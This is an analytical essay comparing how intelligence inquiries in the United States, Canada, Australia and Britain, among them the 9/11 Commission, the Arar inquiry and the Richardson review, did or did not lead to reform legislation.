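Congress combined proposals from both in its intelligence and defence bills for 1997. The director got a deputy for managing the agencies as a group, three assistant directors, and more influence over defence intelligence budgets and appointments. The bills also created a National Imagery and Mapping Agency in the Pentagon, which took over from the CIA and others the job of interpreting satellite pictures. Several of Aspin-Brown's recommendations could count as partial successes, but Zelikow thinks the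 legislation did little to change who controlled the money and the priorities, and that the imagery agency strengthened the Pentagon's position.

Most of these changes would probably have come without the commission. The House staff also wanted a second deputy, and others had already proposed the imagery agency that the commissioners endorsed. Zelikow suggests a slower effect, since many of the insiders who argued about intelligence reform between 2002 and 2004 had learned the issues by taking part in the debates of the 1990s. Four members of Aspin-Brown also served on the president's intelligence advisory board. A two-year deadline for counting results would miss any such influence. But people with a long interest in intelligence tend to end up on such panels anyway, so the commission may have had little effect on their later views.

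### The 9/11 Commission gets its evidence

President Bush's administration opposed an independent commission on the September 2001 attacks. Victims' relatives campaigned for one, and Congress created it by statute in November 2002. The charter, which the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2004) summarises, required the commission to give a full account of the attacks, recommend ways to prevent others, and build on the Joint Inquiry, which the House and Senate intelligence committees were just completing.

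The 9/11 Commission had ten members, five chosen by each party. President Bush named the chairman, Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and Democratic leaders named the vice chairman, former congressman Lee Hamilton. A subpoena needed the agreement of both men or the votes of six members, so neither party could demand documents or adopt a report by majority vote without help from the other.

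The 9/11 Commission subpoenaed several agencies but relied on bargaining and public embarrassment to get information from the White House. The hardest dispute was over the President's Daily Brief, the secret intelligence summary the president receives each morning. In November 2003 the commissioners settled for a deal that let a few of them read the relevant briefs and show the others notes that the White House had reviewed. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, declined to testify in public until she gave in to criticism in the spring of 2004. Soon after her testimony, the White House declassified the brief of 6 August 2001, which warned that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States.

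Warner and McDonald conclude that publicity helped the commission gain access to senior officials and sensitive papers. A president running for re-election could not easily refuse a request that the victims' families supported.

All ten members signed the report of 22 July 2004, which contained 41 recommendations and became a bestseller almost at once.

### From the report to the law of December 2004

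Congress is normally in recess in August, but in 2004, the day after the 9/11 Commission's report appeared, the leaders of both houses announced hearings. The chronology in *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Relyea 2004) shows 27 hearings by 14 committees between 30 July and 26 August, including one with representatives of the victims' families. John Kerry, Bush's opponent in the November election, had quickly endorsed the commission's proposals. On 2 August Bush announced that he too wanted a national intelligence director and a counterterrorism centre.

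The ideas of a national intelligence director and a counterterrorism centre were both older than the 9/11 Commission. By early 2002, a review led by Brent Scowcroft, the first President Bush's national security adviser, had recommended a stronger intelligence director, separate from the CIA. The Joint Inquiry made a director of national intelligence its first recommendation that December. Philip Zelikow, later the commission's executive director, had drafted a plan for a counterterrorism centre for the president's advisory board in 2002. According to him, President George W. Bush adopted a version of the centre in 2003 and put off the rest. Zelikow's June 2004 outline for the commission did not propose a new director, and the commissioners pressed him to include one.

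*How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganising the government, proposed that a national intelligence director work inside the Executive Office of the President and receive the money for national intelligence directly, in an appropriation whose total would be public. The director would have three deputies, each of whom would also hold a senior post in the CIA, the FBI or the Defense Department. A new counterterrorism centre would plan joint operations for all the agencies, and officials chosen to run counterterrorism elsewhere in government would need the approval of the centre's head. Without this right, the commissioners warned, the centre might have impressive authority on paper but little real power.

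Much of the 9/11 Commission's plan for a national intelligence director was not adopted. Bush refused to put the director in the Executive Office of the President. Many Democrats also opposed that location, because they believed the White House had distorted intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. The Senate dropped the proposal for deputies who would hold two jobs. These changes may have mattered less than Bush's decision to keep the total intelligence budget secret. The government hid intelligence spending inside the defence budget, so the money had to pass through the Pentagon and the congressional subcommittees that funded the Pentagon. Publishing the total would have allowed Congress to give the money directly to the director. Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director, thinks Bush may not have realised that keeping the total secret ruled this out.

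Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, repeatedly wrote to Bush to argue against losing control of the money. Bush largely overruled him, but at the last minute Vice President Cheney's office added a clause to the administration's bill to mollify Rumsfeld. The clause stated that nothing in the bill would compromise cabinet secretaries' existing authority. Congress then further weakened the director's budget powers, blurred the counterterrorism centre's role in planning operations, and declined to put the CIA under the director's direct control. The final law let the director move money out of an agency without its department's consent only if the total for the year was below both $150 million and 5% of the agency's intelligence budget.

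Zelikow had warned against this result before the commission existed. He helped write the advisory board's 2002 report, in which the board advised Bush not to create the new post of director unless the director would control budgets and personnel. By October 2004 he was urging former commissioners and their allies in Congress to accept a weaker bill, arguing that a landmark law could be improved later.

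The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act nearly failed. Most House Republicans opposed it, and negotiators from the two houses were deadlocked before the election. On 23 October, Zelikow sent a plea for compromise that infuriated the bill's supporters, who refused to give way. They won only a few token changes by holding out. After winning the election, Bush made the bill his first priority for the closing session of Congress. Congress passed it on 8 December, and Bush signed it on 17 December, 148 days after the 9/11 Commission's report.

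By then the commission had been disbanded for almost four months. Tama quotes the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman, who compares commissions to bees that sting once and then die. This one was an exception because its members raised private money, kept a small staff under the name 9/11 Public Discourse Project, and went on lobbying alongside the families. Zelikow describes daily emails between former commissioners and staff as they worked with Congress and the administration on the bill. Tama attributes the commission's impact to this persistence, the scale of the attacks, and the members' unity. He may well be right, but all three were present together, and one case cannot show which of them were necessary for the law to pass.

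The strongest evidence that the commission mattered is that the president's position changed after it reported. He had shelved the Joint Inquiry's proposal for a director, although it came from the two committees responsible for intelligence barely a year after the attacks. The commission reported 19 months after that proposal, and within two weeks he had endorsed the post. But other circumstances had also changed by 2004. Inspectors had failed to find the weapons that American intelligence had described in Iraq, George Tenet had resigned as Director of Central Intelligence, and an election was approaching. Democrats on the House intelligence committee had also introduced a bill for a new director in April, three months before the report.

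Even without the commission, Congress would probably have made some change to the top of the intelligence agencies within a few years, and the counterterrorism centre already existed in an early form. But without it, a bill opposed by the Pentagon, many at the CIA and most House Republicans seems unlikely to have passed in 2004. Zelikow, who might be expected to claim more for the commission, credits it with political momentum and attributes the form of the law more to the administration and Congress.

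### Reforms that Congress would not apply to itself

The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and warned that its other reforms would not work unless oversight changed. Leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. For intelligence, the commission proposed either one joint committee or a single committee in each house that would both write policy and control funding. The committees would be small, without term limits for members, and the majority party would have only one more seat than the minority.

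Reorganising congressional committees was legally one of the commission's easier proposals to carry out. *Summary of Recommendations* (2004), from the GAO, Congress's audit office, sorted the commission's proposals by whether they needed legislation. Each house could reorganise its committees by changing its own rules, without the president's signature or the other house's consent, so neither Rumsfeld nor the CIA could block the change.

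The 9/11 Commission's call to reform congressional oversight of intelligence and homeland security was politically among its hardest recommendations to carry out. The commissioners observed that committee seats matter to members almost as much as the map of their districts, and the members who would lose power were the ones voting. President Bush had left the subject out of his bill. In October 2004 the Senate abolished term limits on its intelligence committee and gave another committee the lead on homeland security, with many exceptions. It rejected by about three to one a proposal to let the intelligence committee control spending. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005 but let older committees keep much of their jurisdiction.

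The families and the press might have forced Congress to act, as they had forced Rice to testify. But the jurisdiction of an appropriations subcommittee is harder to explain on television than a new intelligence chief, and few voters would have known which members to blame for leaving it unchanged. The case suggests a limit to how much a crisis can help a commission, since the same ten commissioners, with the same report and public support, got much less from Congress when its own members had to give something up.

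The commissioners recommended a board within the executive branch to protect civil liberties, but did not specify its membership or powers. On 27 August Bush created one by executive order. Relyea records that its chairman was the deputy attorney general and that its 19 other members came largely from the intelligence and security agencies. The vague wording had let the president adopt the recommendation on paper in five weeks while leaving the agencies largely to oversee themselves. The December law replaced this board with one made up of presidential appointees, but it was still inside the president's office and had no subpoena power.

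The former commissioners issued progress reports during 2005 and a final report card that December. They graded the government's progress on 41 recommendations, giving one A-minus, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds, five Fs and two incompletes. The new director and the counterterrorism centre each earned a B. Congressional reform of intelligence oversight got a D, and publication of the intelligence budget got an F. The grades are weak evidence of how the agencies were working, because the former commissioners were judging progress on their own proposals and no longer had access to secret files. The grades were more useful as pressure, because they gave reporters a simple story about recommendations that everyone had claimed to support. The project closed at the end of December.

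### The surveillance review of 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents copied by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. One was a secret court order that required part of the telephone company Verizon to give the agency daily records of its customers' calls, including the numbers, times and durations. The NSA had been collecting such records in bulk for years under section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the 2001 attacks. The court that FISA created in 1978 had repeatedly approved the programme. FISA, the Church Committee's most binding reform, was still in force, but the court's judges had heard only the government's side and had accepted a reading of the law that most Americans had no chance to dispute.

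In August President Obama appointed a Review Group of five: Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser; Michael Morell, who had just retired as deputy director of the CIA; and the law professors Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. They had no subpoena power, but they had security clearances, and the president had told the agencies to cooperate.

The report *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* appeared in December with 46 recommendations. It concluded that the telephone records were not essential to preventing attacks, and that the government could have obtained the useful ones in time with ordinary court orders. It proposed that the companies or another private body keep the records and that the government get court approval to search them.

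Obama carried out part of this himself in January 2014. He required the court's approval for searches except in emergencies, and limited analysts to numbers within two steps of a suspect's, down from three. A presidential directive extended some privacy protections to foreigners. He declined to require a judge's approval for national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records from companies. Before publishing the report, the White House had announced that one officer would continue to lead both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, which the group wanted to separate. Swire wrote in 2015 that officials, assessing their own compliance by a generous standard, had told the group that 70% of its recommendations were being adopted "in letter or spirit".

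The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 enacted the Review Group's central proposal. It ended the bulk collection of telephone records, left the records with the phone companies, and required a court order based on a specific search term to obtain them. It also let the FISA court call on outside lawyers in cases that raised new legal questions. The Review Group had wanted a public advocate who could intervene without an invitation, but the act left that choice to the judges.

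The leaks also made it possible to challenge the programme in the ordinary courts. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages. Four months later the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, was able to sue and cite a published order as evidence. Judges disagreed at first, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

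Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, less than a month after that ruling. The Senate had blocked a similar reform bill the previous November, when the programme could continue without new legislation. As the deadline approached, inaction would have ended the NSA's authority, and enough senators preferred a restricted programme to none for the reform to pass.

Congress would probably have ended bulk collection even if Obama had not appointed the group. In July 2013, before he announced it, an amendment to defund the programme failed in the House by only 12 votes. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Jim Sensenbrenner introduced the first version of the USA FREEDOM Act in October, while the group was still at work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which also had access to the classified evidence, concluded in January 2014 that the programme had no adequate legal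 basis.

The five members added a judgment on whether the programme had been useful, which outsiders had suspicions about but could not check. Because one member was a former deputy director of the CIA, the programme's supporters could hardly dismiss the group as uninformed about intelligence. The judgment made it easier for the president to change course and may have moved some votes, though nobody has shown how many. Snowden's leak was harder to replace, because Congress had renewed section 215 in 2011 while the programme was still secret and would probably have done so again without the leak.

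## Comparing intelligence inquiries in Canada, Australia and Britain

An American commission has to persuade a president and two houses of Congress, which different parties may control. In Canada, Australia and Britain, the government that receives an inquiry's report normally has a majority in the lower house and decides which bills the house debates. An inquiry that persuades the cabinet has therefore overcome most of the obstacles to legislation. If the cabinet rejects its recommendations, there are few other ways to get them enacted, because ministers can usually stop a reform by not introducing a bill.

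### How long legislation took

For seven major inquiries since the 1970s, the wait between the report and the first important statute ranged from a few months to twelve and a half years.

| Inquiry | Reported | Recommendations | Statute | Delay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope, first commission (Australia) | 1977 | Many, partly secret | Office of National Assessments Act 1977; ASIO Act 1979 | Months; about 2 years | New analysis agency; wider legal powers |
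| McDonald (Canada) | August 1981 | Well over 200 | Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act, June 1984 | 2 years 10 months | Enforceable limits, new overseer, wider legal powers |
| Hope, second commission (Australia) | December 1984 | Many, partly secret | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act, October 1986 | 1 year 10 months | New overseer |
| Arar policy review (Canada) | December 2006 | 13 | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act, June 2019 | 12 years 6 months | New overseer |
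| Anderson (Britain) | June 2015 | 124 | Investigatory Powers Act, November 2016 | 1 year 5 months | Enforceable limits, new overseer, wider powers |
| Richardson (Australia) | December 2019 | 203 | First amending act, 2022; no bill for the main proposal by mid-2025 | Over 2 years; over 5 years | Limited amendments |
| Foreign interference (Canada) | January 2025 | 51 | Strong and Free Elections Act, June 2026 | Under 1 year 5 months | Enforceable limits on election participants, not on intelligence agencies |

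Six of the seven inquiries led to some legislation within three years. That is no faster than in the United States, where laws followed the 9/11 Commission after about five months and the 2013 surveillance review after about 18 months.

The length of each delay also depends on which statute is treated as the end point. Canada's 2026 election law covers six of the foreign interference inquiry's 51 recommendations. Measuring to Australia's first amending act makes the response to the Richardson review look quick, though the review's central proposal was still pending years later.

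Like the American case histories, these seven cases can't establish a success rate, and they leave out dozens of quieter reviews. Anderson and Richardson were single reviewers without power to compel evidence, so they differ from the judges who ran the other inquiries. The countries also aren't independent of one another. They share intelligence and study each other's laws, and the terms of reference in the Arar Commission's *Policy Review Consultation Paper* (2004) required the judge to examine foreign models. The cases are more useful for identifying where a proposal stalled.

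### McDonald and a new Canadian agency

In July 1977 Pierre Trudeau's government appointed a commission under Justice David McDonald to investigate the security service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The RCMP's commissioner had just conceded that allegations of illegal acts, including a break-in at a Quebec press agency, might have some basis. McDonald had to establish what officers had done and advise on laws and policies for security work. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Royal Commission on Inquiry into Certain Activities*, two former senior officers testified that they knew subordinates occasionally broke the law. RCMP officers said they had told ministers about various activities, but Trudeau and other ministers denied this.

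In 1981 the commission recommended that police comply strictly with the law, that they be allowed to open mail with a judge's permission, and that a civilian agency take over security intelligence. Trudeau's government had a majority and accepted the proposal for a civilian agency, but still took almost three years to create one. Provincial governments and civil liberties groups criticized its first bill, introduced in May 1983, so strongly that a special Senate committee studied the issue. Ministers introduced a revised bill in January 1984.

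The act of June 1984 created the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which opened in July. CSIS needed a warrant from a federal judge to intercept communications or open mail, and a new Security Intelligence Review Committee could inspect its files. The warrant rule was enforceable because a judge could refuse a request. The act also widened the state's lawful powers, since CSIS could now get a warrant for some of what the Mounties had done illegally. That probably made the reform easier for the government to accept, much as legal certainty had helped the American wiretapping law of 1978.

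McDonald also wanted a joint committee of Parliament to scrutinise intelligence. The government did not create one, and Canada had no committee of parliamentarians with access to secret material until 2017.

A second gap concerned the RCMP, which kept responsibility for criminal investigations of terrorism and spying. In *Amending the CSIS Act*, written for Parliament's five-year review of the act, the watchdog, the Security Intelligence Review Committee, judged that the legislation had "generally worked quite well". The BCCLA, a civil liberties group, asked Parliament in *Ensuring the balance*, its submission to the same review, to let the watchdog examine the RCMP's national security work too. Parliament did not, and this became important after September 2001.

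### The Arar inquiry's long wait

In 2002 American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, in New York and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. The RCMP had given the Americans inaccurate information about him. In early 2004 Paul Martin's Liberal government appointed Justice Dennis O'Connor to find out what Canadian officials had done and, separately, to propose an independent body to review the RCMP's national security activities.

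O'Connor published his findings on the case in September 2006, with 23 recommendations. By then Stephen Harper's Conservatives were in office, and they accepted them all. Some involved very little change. The House of Commons of Canada's *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry* includes one for the RCMP to maintain its current approach to supervising national security investigations centrally, and another for the minister to continue issuing directives.

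O'Connor made his most ambitious proposals in the Arar Commission's *A New Review Mechanism for the RCMP’s National Security Activities*, published in December 2006 with 13 recommendations. JURIST's *Arar commission recommends review agency for Canadian RCMP* (2006) reported that he wanted a new agency to review the RCMP and new review arrangements for other departments involved in national security. His terms of reference mentioned only the RCMP. *Arar*, an analysis by the Canadian policy institute IRPP, explains that he read them as covering the whole federal government because agencies had begun to work together so closely after 2001.

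That reading was sensible policy, since a reviewer who could see only the RCMP's files would be unable to follow a case once it moved to another agency. It also gave several departments, including immigration and foreign affairs, a reason to resist a report that had begun as a police matter. This case fits Tama's finding that narrow mandates have more impact, although the change of government is at least as good an explanation.

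On the day the report came out, the public safety minister promised a formal response "in the near future" (openparliament.ca, 2006). Eighteen months later, an MP asked in a written question what the government had done about each of the 13 recommendations, what remained to be done and when (openparliament.ca, 2008). In 2009 a House of Commons of Canada committee complained of a "glaring lack of civilian oversight". Harper's party had no majority in the House at the time, so opposition members could question ministers and produce a critical report. But they could not make the government draft a complicated bill affecting half a dozen departments or spend money on a new agency. Their pressure weakened after Harper won a majority in 2011. In 2013 Parliament strengthened the RCMP's complaints body but left most of the other departments without an independent reviewer.

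Reform came after another change of government, when Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the 2015 election with a promise to revise a recent anti-terrorism law. The resulting act of June 2019 created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can examine the national security work of any federal department and see almost any document except cabinet secrets. In one respect this went beyond O'Connor's design, which had relied on several review bodies linked by a coordinating committee. But the agency makes findings and recommendations and can't order a department to stop anything, so its creation added no enforceable limit.

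### The foreign interference inquiry and the laws around it

From November 2022, Canadian newspapers published leaked intelligence about Chinese interference in the 2019 and 2021 federal elections. Trudeau at first resisted a public inquiry, but his party had no majority and the opposition kept pressing for one. In September 2023, the government appointed Justice Marie-Josée Hogue to lead an inquiry on terms agreed with the other parties. She was to examine interference by China, Russia and others, how intelligence about it had reached decision-makers, and whether the government could detect and counter it.

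Her final report, on 28 January 2025, found some concerning incidents but none that had changed the result in any constituency. It made 51 recommendations, and she wanted the government to consider 24 of them before the next election. In an interview in CTV News' *Not a partisan issue*, the public safety minister expressed hope that Parliament would take up the pressing ones when it returned in late March. Instead, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election for April.

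Departments could still make changes that needed no legislation. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs appearance before the Standing Committee on Procedure* (2026), the officials monitoring election threats held weekly press briefings during the campaign, for the first time in a federal election, in direct response to the inquiry. The foreign ministry also counts as a response a briefing it held to tell diplomats which behaviour Canada considers unacceptable. It held that briefing in November 2024, two months before the final report, because the deputy minister had promised it while testifying. The hearings had therefore changed a small piece of official practice before the report appeared, and a count of reforms that starts from the report's publication would miss that change or date it wrongly.

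The government introduced its main legislative response, Bill C-25, in March 2026. It became law on 18 June, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026). The bill strengthened the rules on party nomination contests and foreign money, including cryptocurrency, and made deceptive deepfakes a crime unless they are obvious parody. In *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, written before the bill passed, the Canadian intelligence specialist Wesley Wark counted six of Hogue's recommendations in it. Counting other measures too, he found action on only eight of the 24 recommendations she had marked as urgent. Those not acted on included a foreign interference strategy and a public mandate for the prime minister's national security adviser.

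These new rules bind political parties, campaigners and foreign agents. Hogue also recommended a formal duty, with thresholds and timelines, to warn members of Parliament targeted by a foreign state. That duty would have constrained the intelligence agencies. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), a February 2026 briefing for the minister, suggested that the minister, if asked why no such protocol existed, reply that work was under way and point to a 2023 ministerial direction that already required CSIS to inform members wherever possible. A minister can change or withdraw a direction without asking Parliament.

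In the Foreign Interference Commission's *Public Inquiry Into Foreign Interference in Federal Electoral Processes and Democratic Institutions*, Hogue had asked for a progress report to Parliament within a year. The same ministerial briefing acknowledged that the government had not tabled one by January 2026 and gave no date. In November 2026 a senior official told a parliamentary committee that more than 80% of the recommendations were "complete or in progress", according to Global News' *CSIS engages Iranian, Jewish communities targeted by foreign interference*. That is about 41 recommendations, but without separate figures for completed and ongoing work, the government could have finished most of them or hardly any. Bill C-25, at least, had become law and was being implemented. In Elections Canada's *Statements and Speeches* (2026), the chief electoral officer told MPs the same week that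 his staff were explaining the new rules to parties and updating their handbooks.

Parliament passed Canada's most powerful law on foreign interference, Bill C-70, in June 2024, seven months before Hogue finished her final report. The law created new criminal offences, widened CSIS's powers to share information and set up a public registry of people acting for foreign governments. NSICOP, a committee of parliamentarians with security clearances, had also asked for all three in its 2024 *Special Report on Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Processes and Institutions*. Hogue's hearings and interim report added to the pressure, but the leaks and the committee's report might well have been enough. ICLMG, a coalition of civil liberties groups, objected that Parliament had passed the bill out of fear and without careful examination, and said the inquiry later showed that the alarm was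 overblown.

Although the government was in a hurry, it then needed more than two years to appoint a commissioner, write regulations, build a secure computer system and put the registry into operation. Public Safety Canada announced in *Government of Canada establishes foreign influence registry* (2026) that the law had taken effect on 4 August 2026. Anyone with an existing arrangement had until early October to register. Bronskill's *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows* (2026) reports that the website showed two registrations on 6 October, although the commissioner had received about 30 submissions over the previous weekend. The government had expected about 1,767 registrants a year. It was too early to blame widespread evasion, but Canadians had so far learned little about foreign influence from the registry.

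### Hope and the Australian watchdog

In 1974 Gough Whitlam's Labor government in Australia appointed Justice Robert Hope to examine how the intelligence agencies worked and who controlled them. After the governor-general dismissed Whitlam in 1975, Malcolm Fraser's conservative government kept the inquiry going, received Hope's reports and legislated. A 1977 act created the Office of National Assessments to analyse intelligence for ministers. A 1979 act gave the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, a fuller legal charter with powers to search and bug under a minister's warrant. Hope later had the chance, rare for the head of an inquiry, to return to his own recommendations.

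The contrast with O'Connor suggests that an inquiry's proposals can survive a change of government. Hope's early advice offered Fraser better intelligence assessments and clearer powers for a security service that conservatives broadly supported, whereas O'Connor offered Harper an additional watchdog.

Labor returned to office in 1983 and soon expelled a Soviet diplomat, Valery Ivanov, after ASIO investigated his dealings with David Combe, a former Labor official. The government appointed Hope again to examine the affair and check how far the agencies had carried out his earlier recommendations. This time he proposed an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, and Parliament created the post in 1986. The Inspector-General has much better access than most commissions, with powers to enter agencies' premises, demand documents and question officials under oath, but can't compel an agency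 to follow the resulting advice.

Hope advised against a parliamentary committee on ASIO, but the Labor government legislated for one in 1986. A count of adopted recommendations would omit this reform, or even record it as a rejection of his advice, although it added to the oversight of the agency he had investigated.

### Accepting nearly everything in the Richardson review

In May 2018 the Australian government commissioned Dennis Richardson, a former head of ASIO and of the departments of defence and foreign affairs, to review the country's intelligence laws. No scandal prompted the review. Under the Attorney-General's Department's *Terms of reference for the Comprehensive Review of the Legal Framework*, he was to examine how well the legislation worked and deliver a classified report by the end of 2019, followed by a public version. The government published that version, with its response,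 on 4 December 2020 (APO 2020).

Richardson made 203 recommendations, 13 of them secret. According to The Canberra Times' *Electronic surveillance laws to be overhauled after major review*, the government accepted 186 of the 190 public ones "in full, in part or in principle". That 98% is far above any adoption rate in the American counts, but a government can accept a recommendation in principle without saying when it will act or how much it will change. Many of the recommendations also suited the government. Richardson judged that existing oversight was robust, and the attorney-general called the government's response an evolution rather than a revolution. Richardson also explained why he rejected some changes that others wanted, and The Strategist's *Richardson intelligence review* considers these explanations useful for answering anyone who proposes the changes again.

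His central proposal was a single act to replace the scattered laws on intercepting calls, hacking computers and using tracking devices. The Conversation's *Major reform of surveillance laws proposed by review* notes that he did not design it to alter the agencies' powers. Clearer law would have helped courts and overseers, but the project was enormous and no minister stood to lose anything by waiting. Parliament passed three acts named after the review between 2022 and 2024, mostly making limited changes to existing statutes. By mid-2025, four and a half years after accepting the idea of a new surveillance act, the government had consulted on it but had not introduced it.

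Lack of parliamentary time is a poor excuse for the delay. The Conversation's *National security review recommends complete overhaul of electronic surveillance* counts 124 acts on the intelligence agencies in the 19 years after September 2001, most of which increased government power or secrecy. Richardson advised against giving the police special powers to disrupt suspects' activity online, one of his few recommendations that the government rejected. Parliament created such powers in August 2021, before it had passed the first of the acts named after his review. The government's control of the legislature made it easy to pass the measure the agencies wanted but did not speed up the reforms Richardson had recommended.

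### Britain's deadline, and when a deadline works

In April 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down the directive under which British phone and internet companies kept records of their customers' communications. The British government feared losing access to the records, and Parliament passed an emergency replacement in four days that July. The Liberal Democrats, the junior partner in the governing coalition, and the Labour opposition both wanted concessions in return for their support. The act therefore required David Anderson, the barrister who served as independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the whole law on surveillance. It also set its main provisions to expire on 31 December 2016.

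Anderson's June 2015 report made 124 recommendations, including a comprehensive new law. The Investigatory Powers Act received royal assent on 29 November 2016, 32 days before the deadline. It added a real limit by requiring a senior judge to approve a minister's interception warrant, and it merged several small watchdogs under one Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Anderson had gone further and recommended that judges rather than ministers issue interception warrants, with ministers certifying only some cases involving defence or foreign policy.

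The act also widened surveillance powers by letting ministers order internet companies to keep records, for up to a year, of which online services each customer connected to. Anderson had advised the government not to put forward any detailed proposal of this kind until it had made a full operational case. The government published its case alongside the draft bill. Agencies also kept their powers to collect data in bulk, which Anderson had been willing to accept with stronger safeguards.

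The sunset clause probably explains the date of the act better than its contents. The emergency powers were due to expire, but the older statute on interception had no end date, so ministers could have replaced only the emergency powers and ignored the rest of Anderson's report. But they wanted more access to internet records, which the Liberal Democrats had blocked before losing office in 2015. Snowden's leaks and a series of court challenges had also made the old law hard to defend. The government therefore had its own reasons to legislate, and the deadline meant it had to do so while Anderson's report was still recent.

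A compulsory review puts much less pressure on a government when the law has no expiry date. Canada's 1984 act required Parliament to review it after five years, and the review committee recommended many amendments in 1990. The government adopted almost none of them, and CSIS kept operating under the existing act.

A government can lose powers it wants to keep if they have an expiry date. After the 2001 attacks, Canada's Parliament allowed police to arrest people preventively and required witnesses to answer questions in terrorism investigations, but only for five years. In February 2007, Harper's minority government asked the House of Commons to renew both powers, and the opposition parties voted them down by 159 to 124. Parliament did not restore them until 2013.

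A sunset clause may achieve little where the government and the main opposition agree to renew the power. In 2003 Australia's Parliament allowed ASIO to have people detained for questioning about terrorism and set the power to expire after three years. In 2006 Parliament extended it for another ten. ASIO never used it, and in 2012 Bret Walker, the first holder of a permanent post reviewing counter-terrorism laws, recommended its repeal. His successor did the same in 2016. Parliament postponed the expiry date three more times before abolishing the detention power in 2020, in an act that also widened ASIO's power to question people without detaining them.

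## Comparing mandates, members and access to secrets

A government has most control over a commission before its first meeting. The founding text, whether a statute, an executive order or a minister's announcement, sets what the members may ask, who chooses them, and which papers they may read and publish. These texts are usually public, so designs are easy to compare. Showing that a design led to more reform is much harder, because governments often choose a design with the likely report in mind.

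### A question that stopped at the agencies

When President Bush set up the Robb-Silberman Commission in February 2004, some critics blamed the intelligence agencies for the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, while others accused the administration of exaggerating what the agencies had told it. In the White House's *Executive Order Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (2004), Bush asked the commissioners to examine only the agencies. They were to judge whether the agencies had the authority, organisation and resources to detect such weapons anywhere in the world, and to compare the prewar intelligence on Iraq with what inspectors later found there.

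In its report, the WMD Commission called the prewar assessments "a major intelligence failure". It also looked into whether officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, and found no evidence that they had. But it explained in a footnote, quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, that its charter went no further and that policymakers' use of the intelligence was "a separate issue".

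On 29 June 2005, three months after the commission's report, the White House announced its response in a fact sheet, *Bush Administration Implements WMD Commission Recommendations* (2005). It endorsed 70 of the 74 recommendations, set three aside for further study and rejected one, which was classified.

A longer document, the White House's *Bush Administration Actions To Implement WMD Commission Recommendations* (2005), puts this more cautiously. Officials had endorsed "the objectives articulated in" the 70 recommendations, which left them free to choose other means. The commissioners wanted inspectors general to be ready to investigate leaks, but the White House gave that job to security and counterintelligence offices. They wanted the CIA to house a directorate for open sources, such as foreign news and websites, but the White House put the programme under the Director of National Intelligence.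 When they asked for a long-term analysis unit and at least one outside research institute, the White House promised to explore alternatives to the unit and thought existing contracts could do the institute's work. It left four of the 74 recommendations unendorsed, including a classified one, so at least one of the four responses above must concern a recommendation it counted as endorsed. PBS News Hour's *White House Orders Intelligence Changes Based on WMD Report* (2005), which covered the official briefing, said simply that the administration had "accepted" 70 of the 74.

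Some of the recommendations the president endorsed were easy to carry out. One required him only to suggest that Congress improve its own oversight of intelligence. Others, such as reorganising the FBI and the Justice Department, were hard and went ahead despite opposition from inside the agencies.

The mandate probably raised the 95% figure by excluding the proposals that Bush was most likely to refuse. If the commissioners had also made ten recommendations about how presidents present intelligence to the public, and Bush had rejected them all, the rate would have fallen to 83% with no change in what happened to the agencies. The mandate can't explain the whole result, though. Bush had appointed the panel himself, and many of its recommendations supplied parts of the plan that the new Director of National Intelligence needed.

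Tama's finding that narrow mandates help concerns how many subjects a panel has, so it doesn't quite cover this case. Robb-Silberman's subject was broad, covering every intelligence agency and weapons programmes from Libya to Afghanistan. Its mandate was narrow only in whom it could criticise. Such a limit may help a commission get its proposals adopted, but partly by protecting the person who adopts them.

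The argument about the war continued after the report came out. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted senior policymakers held accountable along with the agencies. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, thought the report should end all inquiries into the prewar intelligence. According to The Nation, Roberts had promised the previous summer that after the 2004 election his committee would examine how the administration had used the intelligence, but he now considered this pointless. The committee did not finish that examination until June 2008, under a Democratic chairman. It concluded that Bush and his officials had made several claims that the intelligence did not support, and most of the committee's Republicans voted against its report.

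Britain had a similar experience. In February 2004 Tony Blair's government asked a panel led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to review the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because the review would not cover politicians' decisions, and the Conservative leader withdrew his support within weeks. Five years later Blair's successor had to appoint a second inquiry with a broader mandate.

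### Who chooses the members

Congress usually makes its commissions bipartisan by dividing the appointments between the leaders of both parties. Straus (2022) found in *Designing Congressional Commissions* that only a few had a perfectly even split. With an even split, neither side can get a majority for anything the other opposes, so a commission on a divisive subject may do nothing.

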